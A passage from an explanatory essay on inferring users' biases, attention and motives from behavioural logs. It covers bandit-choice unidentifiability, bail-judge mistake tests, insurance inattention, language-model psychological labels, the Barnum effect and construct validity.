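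As a result, any detector that flags 30 percent of people like Ben misses the other 70 percent and also flags 30 percent of people like Ana. An observer who first thinks Ana and Ben are equally likely to have produced the log will still think so after seeing a million repairs.

This argument applies to Thompson sampling and to any other choice rule that depends only on past choices and perceived outcomes, even one that includes perseveration, as long as both people follow the same rule. A more realistic model of how people choose would therefore not be enough to tell the two people apart.

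The misperception can also reverse a person's apparent preference. Someone who recognises only 30 percent of successes and mistakes 80 percent of failures for successes would think Ana's site A worked 55 percent of the time and site B 67.5 percent. This person would come to favour B, the worse site, and would leave the same log as someone for whom B really is better. An assistant that learned from the log would recommend B.

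The theorem depends on the observer not knowing the true success rates. An unbiased person using Ana's sites would choose B for both of the first two repairs 20.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.3 percent for Ana. An observer who knew the success rates and had logs from enough people could detect the difference. Biechy and colleagues suggest that the logs of many users in one shared environment might reveal what that environment is like. But if the environment can vary freely from person to person, a population of biased users can produce the same logs as a population of unbiased ones.

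The simulations agree with the theorem. Two kinds of classifier, trained on up to 800 choices from each of 10,000 biased and 10,000 unbiased simulated users, were right 50.0 percent of the time, as was the best possible statistical rule. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored between 48.8 and 50.7 percent in a similar test. Since the proof guarantees this result, the simulations mainly confirm that the code matches the mathematics.

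### Adding the outcomes

Ana and Ben become distinguishable if the log also records whether each repair really worked. After a first repair with A fails, Ben returns to A with probability 1/3. Ana returns with probability 0.4 (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3), because she sometimes believes the repair worked. After a real success, both return with probability 2/3. Habit would make people return more often after both successes and failures, so with enough data these return rates could also help separate misperception from habit.

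In the simulations, an observer that saw the outcomes moved towards certainty about the type of user, while one that saw only the actions stayed at 50 percent. The simulated task was easier than the one a company would face, because there were only two possible types of user and their environments had different success rates.

Few logs contain such outcomes. A repair site's logs show which page a visitor opened, but usually not whether the washing machine now works. A marketing platform's logs may be more likely to include outcomes, if someone later checks whether an analyst's report was right.

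### Making an option fail on purpose

Fixed misperception is a crude model of bias, because Ana misreads failures just as often when she distrusts a site as when she relies on it. Biechy and colleagues therefore also modelled confirmation bias, where the more highly users rate an option, the more likely they are to misread its failures. Each misread failure raises the rating, which makes the user more likely to misread the next one. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 such users got stuck on an option that worked half the time, although another worked 80 percent of the time.

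The theorem does not cover this kind of bias, and it is an open question whether an observer could detect it from actions alone. But Biechy and colleagues found an intervention that can reveal it, in which the observer makes the user's favoured option fail repeatedly and watches whether the user abandons that option.

In the main test, users begin with an estimate of 5/6, or 0.83, for the favoured option. After 16 failures, an unbiased user's estimate falls to 5/22, or 0.23, which is lower than the initial estimates for the two alternatives (0.33 and 0.38). A user who mistakes all 16 failures for successes ends up with an estimate of 21/22, or 0.95, and is very likely to keep choosing the option.

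The test had two versions. In the forced version, the user had to keep choosing the option while it failed, and the observer then looked at the next free choice. In the unforced version, the user chose freely, and the option failed whenever they picked it. With equal numbers of biased and unbiased users, the observer could classify 95 percent of them correctly after about 16 forced or 27 unforced rounds. Unbiased users experienced fewer failures in the unforced version, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1, because they soon started choosing something else.

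These results are for an extreme bias. With the settings in the main test, a user whose estimate is 0.83 misreads all but about one in 3,600 failures as successes. Under a weaker setting, where the user at first misreads eight failures in nine, the forced test needed about 24 rounds, and the unforced test did not reach the same accuracy within 600. When Qwen3-4B played the user, it reported at most 35 percent of failures as successes. If human confirmation bias is closer to that level, these tests may take far longer or not work at all.

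The observer also has to know how firmly the user held the original belief. An unbiased user whose estimate of 0.83 came from about 600 earlier tries would still estimate 0.81 after 16 failures, and would be right to stay with the option.

Withholding successes cannot detect some fixed biases. Suppose Carla recognises every failure but only four in five successes. To her, sites that work 75 and 50 percent of the time seem to work 60 and 40 percent of the time, so her log also matches Ben's. Both recognise forced failures, so their logs still match when successes are withheld. Guaranteed successes could distinguish them, because Carla would miss some and Ben would not. Forced failures would eventually distinguish Ana from Ben, since she misreads some of them, but Biechy and colleagues do not calculate how many this would take.

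No human took part in these tests. Real people might abandon an option because a run of failures annoyed them, or stay with it out of habit. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use and say fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. They recommend testing people only with their consent, when little is at stake, and with counter-evidence they can check themselves.

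### Mistakes in bail decisions

Researchers who cannot control outcomes can sometimes find the missing information in existing records. With click models, for example, they can use records of search results that have swapped places. Economists have applied similar reasoning to decisions where nobody can rearrange the options.

One example is bail. Between 2008 and 2013, judges in New York City were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court when deciding whether to release them before trial. A judge who released someone at high risk may have misjudged that risk, but may also have been especially reluctant to detain that kind of defendant, or have noticed something reassuring in the courtroom that nobody recorded.

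The outcomes are also incomplete, since detained defendants had no opportunity to miss court. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judges, explains that researchers cannot simply use released defendants' outcomes to infer what detained defendants would have done. Judges may have jailed people for reasons missing from the data, so the two groups may differ in ways researchers cannot see.

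In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) shows that accurate beliefs are compatible with almost any pattern of decisions unless researchers make two kinds of assumption. The first, an *exclusion restriction*, is that some factor affects one part of a decision but not another. For example, a history of missed court dates might affect how risky a defendant seems without affecting how much the judge minds detaining someone who would have returned. The second limits what the missing outcomes could have been. In New York, judges received cases almost at random within a given courtroom and shift, so lenient judges' cases show what might have happened if stricter judges had released more people.

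Suppose a strict judge hears 100 low-risk cases, releases 60 defendants and detains 40. Five of the 60 miss court. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and nine of them miss court. Even if the ten detained defendants would all have missed court, the total could not exceed 19 in 100. The same limit should apply to the strict judge's cases, so at most 14 of the 40 detained defendants (35 percent) would have missed court.

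The strict judge also releases some high-risk defendants, 45 percent of whom miss court. If the two groups differ only in ways that affect risk, the judge should apply the same cut-off to both, releasing people who seem less risky and detaining those who seem riskier. What the judge learns in the courtroom may change who falls on each side, but if the judge's beliefs are accurate, the people released cannot be riskier on average than the people detained. Here the people released are riskier on average by at least ten percentage points, so the judge must have misjudged the risks.

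Rambachan applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who made 243,118 decisions in total. An earlier comparison of the city's judges with an algorithm had pooled their decisions, which required assuming that all the judges had the same preferences and equally good private information. Rambachan tested each judge separately and allowed both to vary. After a correction for testing many judges, between 20 and 32 percent failed, depending on whether the test allowed race, age or the severity of the charge to affect a judge's preferences. These figures are lower bounds because the test can miss a judge's mistakes. The version published in 2024 also estimates that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes.

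The judges who failed treated the most and least risky defendants as more alike than they were. Rambachan suggests that inattention could be the reason but did not test this. The study therefore provides evidence of mistaken beliefs without identifying the bias behind them.

Even the evidence of mistakes depends on the exclusion restriction. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) give the example of family circumstances that the records leave out. If these circumstances made a defendant more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to detain them, a deliberate choice could look like a mistake. Varying the list of characteristics that may affect a judge's preferences helps only with recorded characteristics.

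The random assignment is also slightly uncertain, since statistical checks supported it overall and in every subgroup except young Black defendants. The results may not describe current practice, because New York substantially changed its bail rules in 2019.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined a sample of decisions from Harris County, Texas, that seemed impossible to explain from the data. Every one involved a data error, charges outside the county, or case details missing from the dataset. Rambachan's test allows for unrecorded details that affect only a judge's estimate of risk, but mistakes in the recorded outcomes could still distort its results.

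### What insurance customers consider

People who keep the same insurance plan every year may like it, find switching too much trouble, or never look at the alternatives. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) show how price changes can help separate these explanations without a record of which plans people looked at.

If people compare every plan, only the differences in price should matter, so raising the price of their current plan by $100 should cause as much switching as cutting the price of every other plan by $100. People who look around only when their own plan gets worse will switch more after the price increase.

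In an invented market with two plans, 10 percent of customers switch from their current plan to its rival. This rises to 18 percent if the current plan's price goes up by $100, but only to 12 percent if the rival's price falls by $100. Customers who compare the plans see the same price difference in both cases, so they should choose the rival equally often. The price increase must therefore lead 1.5 times as many customers (18/12) to compare the plans as the price cut does.

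We cannot tell from these numbers what share of people compared the plans. It could have risen from 20 to 30 percent, or from 40 to 60 percent if each person who compared them was half as likely to choose the rival. To determine which, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl need a further assumption. They could assume that everyone would start looking if their current plan became expensive enough. In their applications, they instead assume that attention rises with price along a curve of a particular mathematical shape.

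Earlier studies typically assumed that some factor, such as price, affected attention or preferences but not both. The newer method lets the price of the current plan affect both, but it still needs a narrower exclusion restriction, which in the two-plan example is that a cheaper rival must not prompt people to start looking. The method also assumes that a dollar matters equally whichever plan it pays for, and that the unmeasured influences on attention are unrelated to those on preferences. An advertisement that made people notice a plan and like it more would violate the last assumption.

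To test the method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl asked 149 Yale students to make 50 choices each from random subsets of ten products, with more expensive products more likely to appear. They then estimated the students' preferences from the prices and choices, without using their record of which products had appeared. A standard model, which assumed that all ten products were always available, gave a price sensitivity of 0.05. Accounting for the actual subsets gave 0.17, and the new method gave 0.16 or 0.20, depending on how they fitted it. This is good evidence that the mathematics works with real preferences, but weaker evidence about attention, because a computer chose what each student could see, using the same kind of rule that the new method assumes.

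They also studied 79,286 people in Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme for older people. Nearly 94 percent kept their previous plan. Switching was almost three times as sensitive to the premium of a person's current plan as to the premiums of rival plans, which is the pattern inattention would produce. If everyone had considered every plan, adjusting to a new one would have to be as unwelcome as paying $1,224 to explain why so few people switched. Allowing for inattention reduced this figure to $287. Under the model, only about 15 percent of people looked beyond their current plan in a given year.

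The difference matters for a proposal to move people automatically into the cheapest plan while allowing them to switch back. The model in which everyone considers every plan predicts that all of those moved would return to their old plans, while the model with inattention predicts that 96 percent would stay. Nobody had tried the policy, so the researchers could not check either prediction.

Loyalty could also result from the paperwork of switching, or from a lasting preference for a brand. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl investigated both explanations by looking at low-income people whom the programme had randomly assigned to new plans. Those who later lost their subsidy went back to their old plans unusually often, so paperwork was probably not a large obstacle. They were no more likely than usual to choose other plans from the same brand, which is evidence against a strong brand preference. But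 there was no record of which plans people had considered, so the 15 percent estimate still depends on the model's assumptions about attention.

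## Psychological labels written by language models

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had to specify how attention responds to price to estimate how many insurance customers had looked at other plans. With a language model, a researcher can skip this step, give the model a log, and ask in plain English what the person was thinking. The answer, also in plain English, still depends on psychological assumptions, but these come from the model's training and are hard to inspect.

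Researchers have used language models to label single actions in a search, to describe what people are doing at their computers, and to infer motives from several days of activity. The further an inference goes beyond the recorded behaviour, the harder it is to say what evidence would show it to be wrong.

### Searching as foraging

Zerhoudi and Granitzer took their labels from information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information with animals looking for food. In this theory, information comes in *patches*, such as a page of search results. People judge whether an item is worth opening by its *scent*, which includes cues such as its title. Their *diet* is the range of items they are willing to consider.

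The theory also predicts when someone should leave a patch. Suppose a web page yields six useful facts in the first minute, four in the second and one in the third, and finding another page takes a minute. A reader who leaves each page after one minute collects six facts every two minutes, or 3 per minute. Leaving after two minutes gives ten facts every three minutes, or 3.3 per minute, and leaving after three gives only 2.75. The reader does best by leaving after two minutes, even though a third minute would yield another useful fact.

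Zerhoudi and Granitzer use the theory's vocabulary without these calculations. They define six labels, which apply to web searches, questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and film ratings on MovieLens:

| Label | Example from web search | Example from film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| FollowingScent | Typing a specific query | Rating several films by one director |
| ApproachingSource | Clicking a result that matches the query | Choosing a much-anticipated film to rate |
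| DietEnrichment | Narrowing "laptops" to "lightweight laptops for travel" | Trying a new genre |
| PoorScent | Clicking nothing and searching again | Giving a low rating |
| LeavingPatch | Ending the session after several searches without a click | Stopping after several low ratings |
| ForagingSuccess | Finding the answer on the results page | Giving four or five stars |

Some terms change meaning when they become labels. In the theory, leaving a patch is part of an efficient search, but the label LeavingPatch means the person gave up after repeated failures. Scent is what people perceive before they open an item, yet a low rating for a film counts as poor scent.

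### An analyst, a critic and a judge

Language models in three roles produce each label. The analyst, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the complete session, labels every action and justifies each label. The critic, GPT-4o, looks for inconsistencies and other explanations. If it disagrees with a label, it must propose and justify a different one. The judge, also GPT-4o, reads both arguments and chooses the final label. Since the critic and the judge are the same model, an error that GPT-4o tends to make can go uncorrected in both steps. Human experts settle the 1 percent of cases in which the analyst and the critic disagree most.

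The evidence for the labels' accuracy comes from 500 sessions that three doctoral students labelled by hand. The students' agreement with one another was fairly high, at 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models matched the human labels 92.4 percent of the time.

Zerhoudi and Granitzer used the 500 sessions to decide which model should play which role, took the examples in the prompts from them, and adjusted the prompts until the accuracy reached 92.4 percent. They still call these sessions "held-out", a term for data that developers keep back for a final test. Reusing the sessions this way makes the system look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts that are each 88 percent accurate. If the prompts' errors on 500 cases are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91 percent by luck. A fair test would use sessions that played no part in the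 tuning.

A simple rule that gives each type of action its usual label might also have done well, without inferring anything about what users were thinking. Half of the labels in the AOL search data are ApproachingSource, which Zerhoudi and Granitzer attribute to the large number of clicks. On Stack Overflow, 59 percent are DietEnrichment, which they link to comments and edits. They don't report how accurate such a rule would be.

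Even perfect accuracy would show only that the models label a log as the students do, because nobody asked the AOL users in 2006 whether they were confused. Zerhoudi and Granitzer accept this and describe the labels as plausible inferences rather than measurements.

### Shuffling the labels

If the labels capture something real, they should help to predict what people do next. Zerhoudi and Granitzer trained one neural network on the text and type of each action, and a second that also received the labels. A third network, the *shuffled-label control*, received the same labels in random order within each session. Adding any extra input can change how well a network learns, so they counted an improvement as genuine only if the network with the labels in their real order predicted better than the control.

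The labels seemed most useful for film ratings. These are the networks' F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of actual cases that the network finds:

| What the network predicts on MovieLens | No labels | Labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the session continues | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.695 |
| Whether the next rating is high | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.703 |
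| Whether the person tries something new | 0.667 | 0.679 | 0.667 |
| Whether the session includes a high rating | 0.667 | 0.773 | 0.785 |

The labels raised the score by 7.7 percent on average, but shuffled labels did almost as well. Compared with the shuffled labels, the original labels averaged 0.4 percent better on MovieLens, 0.4 percent worse on Stack Overflow and 0.1 percent worse on AOL. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so differences this small could be noise.

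Zerhoudi and Granitzer were right to include the control, because the gains would have looked impressive without it. They suggest that the shuffled labels helped because any additional input can make training more stable. A simpler explanation is that shuffling a session's labels doesn't change the number of each type. If someone gives two low ratings and one high one, the shuffled network still receives two PoorScent labels and one ForagingSuccess label. The control therefore tests whether the order of the labels matters, but provides little evidence about whether they contain information.

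This matters for the last row of the table, where the network sees the first three actions of a session and predicts whether the whole session will include a rating of at least four stars. A high rating is by definition an example of ForagingSuccess. If that label marks a high rating among the first three actions, the answer is already known, regardless of the order of the labels.

The network without labels may not have had the star ratings, as Zerhoudi and Granitzer don't state whether the text it was given included them. They explain the gains by noting that the types of action on MovieLens don't distinguish high ratings from low ones. If the text left out the stars, the labels may simply have passed on recorded ratings under psychological names. Similarly, in an earlier version of the study, the labels helped more on AOL because the comparison network was not given the types of action.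 Most of this advantage disappeared once the network had them. Giving the MovieLens network the star ratings would show whether the labels add anything beyond the ratings.

The labels can also give away the outcome being predicted. The analyst reads the whole session before labelling any of it, and LeavingPatch can mean that the session ended after several failed searches. A network that has to predict whether the session continues may therefore receive the answer in this label. The paper's own example has this problem. A network without labels wrongly classifies a search as not abandoned, and adding the labels corrects the error, but the last label is LeavingPatch. Zerhoudi and Granitzer recognise that studying causes would require labels based only on past actions, but a fair test of prediction requires them just as much.

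### Statements with a confidence score

A fixed list of six labels can describe only a little about a person. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a language model write any plausible statements and attach a confidence score to each.

Their system takes screenshots as a person works, and one model turns them into text. A second model explains what the person seems to be doing, writes a statement about them, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The system then retrieves related older statements for the model to revise. The model also sets the new confidence scores directly, without a formula. In one example, the older statement is that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. After the user sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the model changes the statement to say that ice cream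 recipes regularly distract the user, and raises the confidence to 10.

A confidence score is useful if it matches how often the statements are true. Shaikh and colleagues asked people to mark statements about themselves as accurate or inaccurate, then calculated the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the statement is accurate and 0 if it isn't. A statement with a confidence of 0.8 adds 0.04 if it is accurate and 0.64 if it isn't, so lower scores are better.

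In the first study, 18 people let the system read their last 200 emails. They marked 76 percent of its statements as accurate, including all those in which it had the highest confidence. The Brier score was 0.17, and most of the error came from underconfidence. In the second study, the system watched five people's screens for five days. They marked 79 percent of its statements as accurate, and the Brier score was 0.28.

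Shaikh and colleagues describe both results as well calibrated, but comparing them with a constant confidence makes this doubtful. In the email study, giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would score about 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24), almost the same as the real system. In the screen study, a constant 0.79 would score about 0.17, much better than the real system's 0.28, and even a constant 0.5 would score 0.25. A constant confidence can't distinguish good statements from bad ones, so the screen study provides no evidence that the system's confidence scores were helpful. Raising all of them might have fixed part of the problem, since the system was usually too cautious.

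Shaikh and colleagues also point out that accuracy alone proves little, because a system could always write that the user is using a computer. They therefore asked people to compare statements from the full system with statements from simpler versions. The full system won 62 percent of its comparisons, although the simpler versions were about as accurate. Its mistakes included confidently inferring one person's interests from a phishing email.

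### Motives inferred over several days

Zhao and colleagues consider such statements accurate but shallow. Their method, behavior latticing, looks for motives that connect many observations. A language model first turns screenshots into notes about what the user does and may be feeling. A second model groups each day's notes and writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group. A note can support several insights. The model then repeats the process with the insights from different days, tracking which recur and which belong to a single setting.

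For example, the system detected that one person kept checking Instagram likes, rankings in coding competitions and other people's salaries, and inferred that he judged himself by external measures. He knew about each of these activities but said he would not have connected them.

The instructions bias the model towards dramatic psychological interpretations. It must look for tensions and contradictions, and write at least three insights about each set of observations, even if the person had an uneventful day.

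Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days, then rated these insights and the statements from Shaikh and colleagues' system. They gave 174 ratings in total, on a scale from −3 to +3:

| | Insights about motives | Statements from Shaikh and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| "Reveals something important about who I am" | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| "Accurate" | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in depth is large and statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method adds depth without losing accuracy, but their results don't support the claim about accuracy well. The insights scored lower on accuracy, and the difference was significant in one of three tests (p = 0.04) and narrowly missed significance in the other two (p = 0.08 and 0.09). With only nine people, the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that accuracy was unaffected.

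A second study with 12 other people found two kinds of error. The system described the time a man spent cooking with friends as being in tension with his research. He agreed that the two competed for time but not that this was bad for him, although the description made him wonder whether his life was in disarray. The system had observed a woman only during her spring break, so several of its insights reflected that week rather than how she usually saw herself. Another participant thought some insights were overdramatic.

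This study also tested whether the insights were useful. An AI agent proposed ways to help with each person's tasks, using either the insights or ordinary facts about the task. People rated the proposals based on insights as better at addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and equally useful for the immediate task. This is somewhat better evidence than agreement with a description, because a wrongly inferred motive should often lead to unhelpful suggestions. But people can like a suggestion for reasons unrelated to the motive behind it, as most students would probably welcome a plan with regular breaks.

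### What agreement proves

In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them a supposedly individual description. Everyone received the same text, mostly copied from an astrology book. It said, for example, that they tended to be critical of themselves and were sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. On average, the students rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the *Barnum effect*, the tendency of people to accept vague statements that fit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of themselves.

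Language models can produce large numbers of vague statements that people accept as accurate descriptions of themselves. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines Chinese social media posts about fortune-telling with the chatbot DeepSeek, which some users called scarily accurate. It attributes this mainly to the Barnum effect and confirmation bias, and notes that people are more likely to post about a striking success than a failure. In interviews for *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), users matched vague predictions to events in their own lives. One user put off resigning because the prediction agreed with their existing worries.

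Systems that read users' screens have real evidence about them, but some of their statements sound like a fortune-teller's. Shaikh and colleagues' examples of accurate statements include that a user values their privacy and knows that investments can lose money. Some of their participants compared the system to an online personality quiz, and one recommended it as a replacement for zodiac signs. Zhao and colleagues' system wrote that one person's productivity tools "signal an intent to work but do not always direct behavior". That description might fit most of the nine raters, eight of whom were graduate students in computer science.

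A researcher could measure the Barnum effect by showing people statements about someone else without saying so. If people accepted 85 percent of the statements inferred from their own screens and 80 percent of those inferred from a stranger's, using the right person's screen would have raised acceptance by only five percentage points. Neither study made this comparison. Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of statement about the same person, and their question about depth may have favoured Barnum statements, which tend to feel personal.

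The Barnum effect is unlikely to explain all of the agreement, because some statements were very specific. A stranger would probably not accept the one about Instagram likes, coding rankings and salaries. People also rejected some statements, which would be less likely if they were willing to agree with anything.

### Why people misreport their reasons

A specific statement about a person's motive can be wrong even if the person agrees with it. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and instead report causes that seem plausible. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and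 almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

In a 2005 study of *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

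These findings raise a problem for a method that promises to tell people things they don't know about themselves. If users don't know their own motives, their agreement cannot confirm that the system has found the right one, and if they do know, the system could ask them. Zhao and colleagues could plausibly reply that people often recognise a motive they would have struggled to put into words, which fits the experience of the man who had never connected his habits. But participants in the choice-blindness experiments also seemed to recognise their own reasons, even though they were explaining the choice of a face they had not chosen.

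The same evidence means that a user's disagreement does not prove a statement about them wrong. A shopper who denied that an item's position influenced their choice would have been mistaken. But if a system treats agreement as confirmation and disagreement as a lack of self-knowledge, nothing a user says can count as evidence against its statements.

### The case for asking anyway

Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's reports of what caused their behaviour. They did not claim that people don't know what they are trying to do or whether an answer pleased them. Morris and colleagues found that people can identify even the reasons for their choices of homes and films better than outsiders can.

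In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to record their thoughts while using a chatbot for tasks of their own choosing. Participants wrote down why they had sent a message or what they thought of the reply, and the chatbot never saw these notes. One participant asked for help preparing for a trip. The message gave no sign that they were anxious because they had little experience of travelling abroad. They found the reply too generic but didn't say so, and asked for something more structured.

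Three leading models generated guesses about these thoughts from the conversations. Another language model rated how closely the guesses matched the users' own notes on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The average score was 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, even though the input for guessing a reaction usually included the user's next message. Several reasons often fit the same message, and choosing between them may require facts that the user never mentioned.

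The notes contained about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages. They also helped models predict users' next messages, raising the average similarity to the actual messages from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. Part of this improvement may be unsurprising, since someone who has just noted that an answer is too long may well ask for a shorter one. Still, a company that wants to know whether its answers satisfy people can learn more by asking them than by guessing from their messages.

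Asking people to report their thoughts also has disadvantages. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may think differently when they know they will have to write their thoughts down, and that the notes contain only what people are aware of. People who answer days later also have more opportunity to invent a tidy explanation. Wang and colleagues questioned online shoppers as they acted, then used the answers to build a test in which a model must predict both the shopper's next action and the shopper's explanation for it.

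### Tests against independent reports

A model that reads the same record twice should at least infer the same state both times. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States*, tested this by having three language models repeatedly assess recorded calls to a call centre. Only 31 of 213 measures of the callers' states and behaviour met the criteria for reliability. Some of the unstable measures can still be useful when averaged, because random errors tend to cancel out. But a service that responded to a single reading of "frustrated" might be reacting to noise in the model rather than to the caller.

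A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so researchers need to check its answers against another source. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) used questionnaires filled in by 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts, who also donated their private Instagram messages. Ten language models read the messages from a 30-day period and predicted the adolescents' questionnaire answers. The adolescents filled in the questionnaires without seeing any model's conclusions, which rules out the Barnum effect.

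The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the answers when the models used the more successful way of searching the messages:

| What the questionnaire measured | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 0.31 |
| Hostility or exclusion by peers | 0.27 |
| Belonging | 0.05 |
| Disturbed sleep | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | −0.14 |
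| Social support | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | −0.23 |

The models had modest success with events that can occur in a message, such as an insult or a conversation about self-harm, but none with states that depend on how the adolescents experienced their lives. The sample was only about 80 people, so the negative correlations may be due to chance, but they make a strong positive relationship unlikely.

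The same predictions look much better when scored by how close they are to the real scores. For comparing oneself with others, they were 83 percent close on average, even though the correlation was negative. This can happen when a model gives everyone a similar score near the middle of the scale. If three people score 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a model predicts 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9, the predictions are 82 percent close but rank the three people in exactly the wrong order. A service could not use such predictions to tell which of its users need help.

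Ding and colleagues also read 204 of the models' explanations for their predictions. Messages offering emotional support were the most common evidence cited for how supported someone felt, at 32 percent. These messages show that a friend tried to help, but some of the adolescents who received them still reported that they did not feel supported.

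## Testing whether an inferred state is real

Counting the supportive messages a teenager receives may not measure how supported the teenager feels. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept in its name. Psychologists have studied how to test it since the 1950s because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly and compare it with a test score. Researchers with unlabelled logs have the same problem.

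### What the name of a measure claims

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweaty palms needs just that correlation, but one who says the test measures proneness to anxiety must also rule out other explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, in which case the correlation should change if the students' money is threatened instead of their grades.

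Cronbach and Meehl then add more invented results. The scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense each student is (0.45), with how badly students think after painful electric shocks (0.55) and with an established anxiety questionnaire (0.68). They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Together, these results make a reasonable case for using the word "anxiety", although no single one would justify it.

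*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to computer systems and separates validity from reliability. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. One model that rated teachers from their pupils' test scores was very unreliable, giving the New York teacher Tim Clifford 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

A measure can be reliable and predict well, yet capture something other than what it is named for. Some American health systems use models to find the patients who most need extra care, and many of these models predict how much each patient's care will cost. Costs are easy to record, and a model could forecast them accurately and consistently. But they depend on access to care as well as on illness, so a score that forecasts them well can still be a poor measure of need. Black and white patients with similar needs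 had very different costs, and only 18 percent of the patients one model selected were Black.

Sinha and colleagues' anchoring detector would have the same fault if its weights mainly reflected an analyst's experience with the platform.

Jacobs and Wallach regard construct validity as a matter of degree, so no single test settles it. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

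### Recovering known values from simulated people

A test of *parameter recovery* checks whether a method returns the parameter values that researchers gave to simulated people. Zhu and colleagues' method passed this test for forgetting.

Recovery also shows how much agreement to expect between two estimates for the same person. Suppose the estimates from each of two tasks correlate at 0.7 with the true values, and their errors are unrelated. The two sets of estimates will then correlate at only 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), even if each person's true value is the same in both tasks. A correlation of 0.45 in real data would then be close to the best possible result, while 0.1 would be a clear failure.

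In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) used simulations to find how strongly estimates from different tasks could correlate, given the error in those estimates. They gave three learning tasks to 291 people aged 8 to 30 and estimated each person's learning rates, forgetting and randomness of choice. They then simulated people who had the same values in every task and analysed them in the same way. Among the simulated people, each estimate from one task predicted the matching estimate from the others. Most of the correlations between tasks were significantly lower in the real data, so estimation error could not fully explain why people's estimates differed between tasks.

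Passing the test proves little about real people, who may not behave as the model assumes. In Sugawara and Katahira's simulations, for example, fitting the perseveration model to choices generated with unequal learning rates falsely indicated perseveration.

### Agreement with a different kind of measurement

The next test compares the inferred state with separate evidence of the same state, as Joachims and colleagues did when they checked clicks against an eye tracker. The evidence has to come from a different kind of data. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Scores based on arrest records would probably agree with one another, but all of them would miss crimes that did not lead to an arrest. Two bias detectors that use the same clicks could likewise agree because they share the same errors. Users' ratings of descriptions written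 about them are also weak evidence, since people readily accept vague statements about themselves.

Mood and stress suit this test because people can report them many times a day. They are also plausibly linked to behaviour, since emotions can affect attention and muscle control and so might change how people move a computer mouse. In *Show me how you use your mouse*, Freihaut and Göritz (2024) gave 179 people an app that ran once an hour for two weeks. Each time, it recorded five minutes of ordinary mouse use, set a short clicking task, and asked people how pleasant and how calm or excited they felt. The app collected 10,760 sets of data.

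Freihaut and Göritz trained an algorithm on the first 80 percent of each person's data and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a version that knew only who the person was and could therefore learn nothing except that person's usual mood. These are the shares of the variation in mood that each version explained:

| | Identity only | Identity and mouse data |
|---|---|---|
| Calm or excited, ordinary use | 52% | 44% |
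| Pleasant or unpleasant, ordinary use | 58% | 47% |
| Calm or excited, clicking task | 52% | 44% |
| Pleasant or unpleasant, clicking task | 60% | 50% |

The mouse data made every prediction worse, probably because the algorithm learned patterns that were only noise. Without the comparison, explaining 44 percent of the variation might have looked like a success.

Statistical significance could also have misled readers. For ordinary mouse use, adding a single feature of mouse movement to a model with no mouse data significantly improved the fit to pleasantness ratings in 18 of 45 cases. But the largest improvement in the variation explained was less than 0.05 percentage points. With more than 10,000 observations, even a relationship too weak to be useful can be significant.

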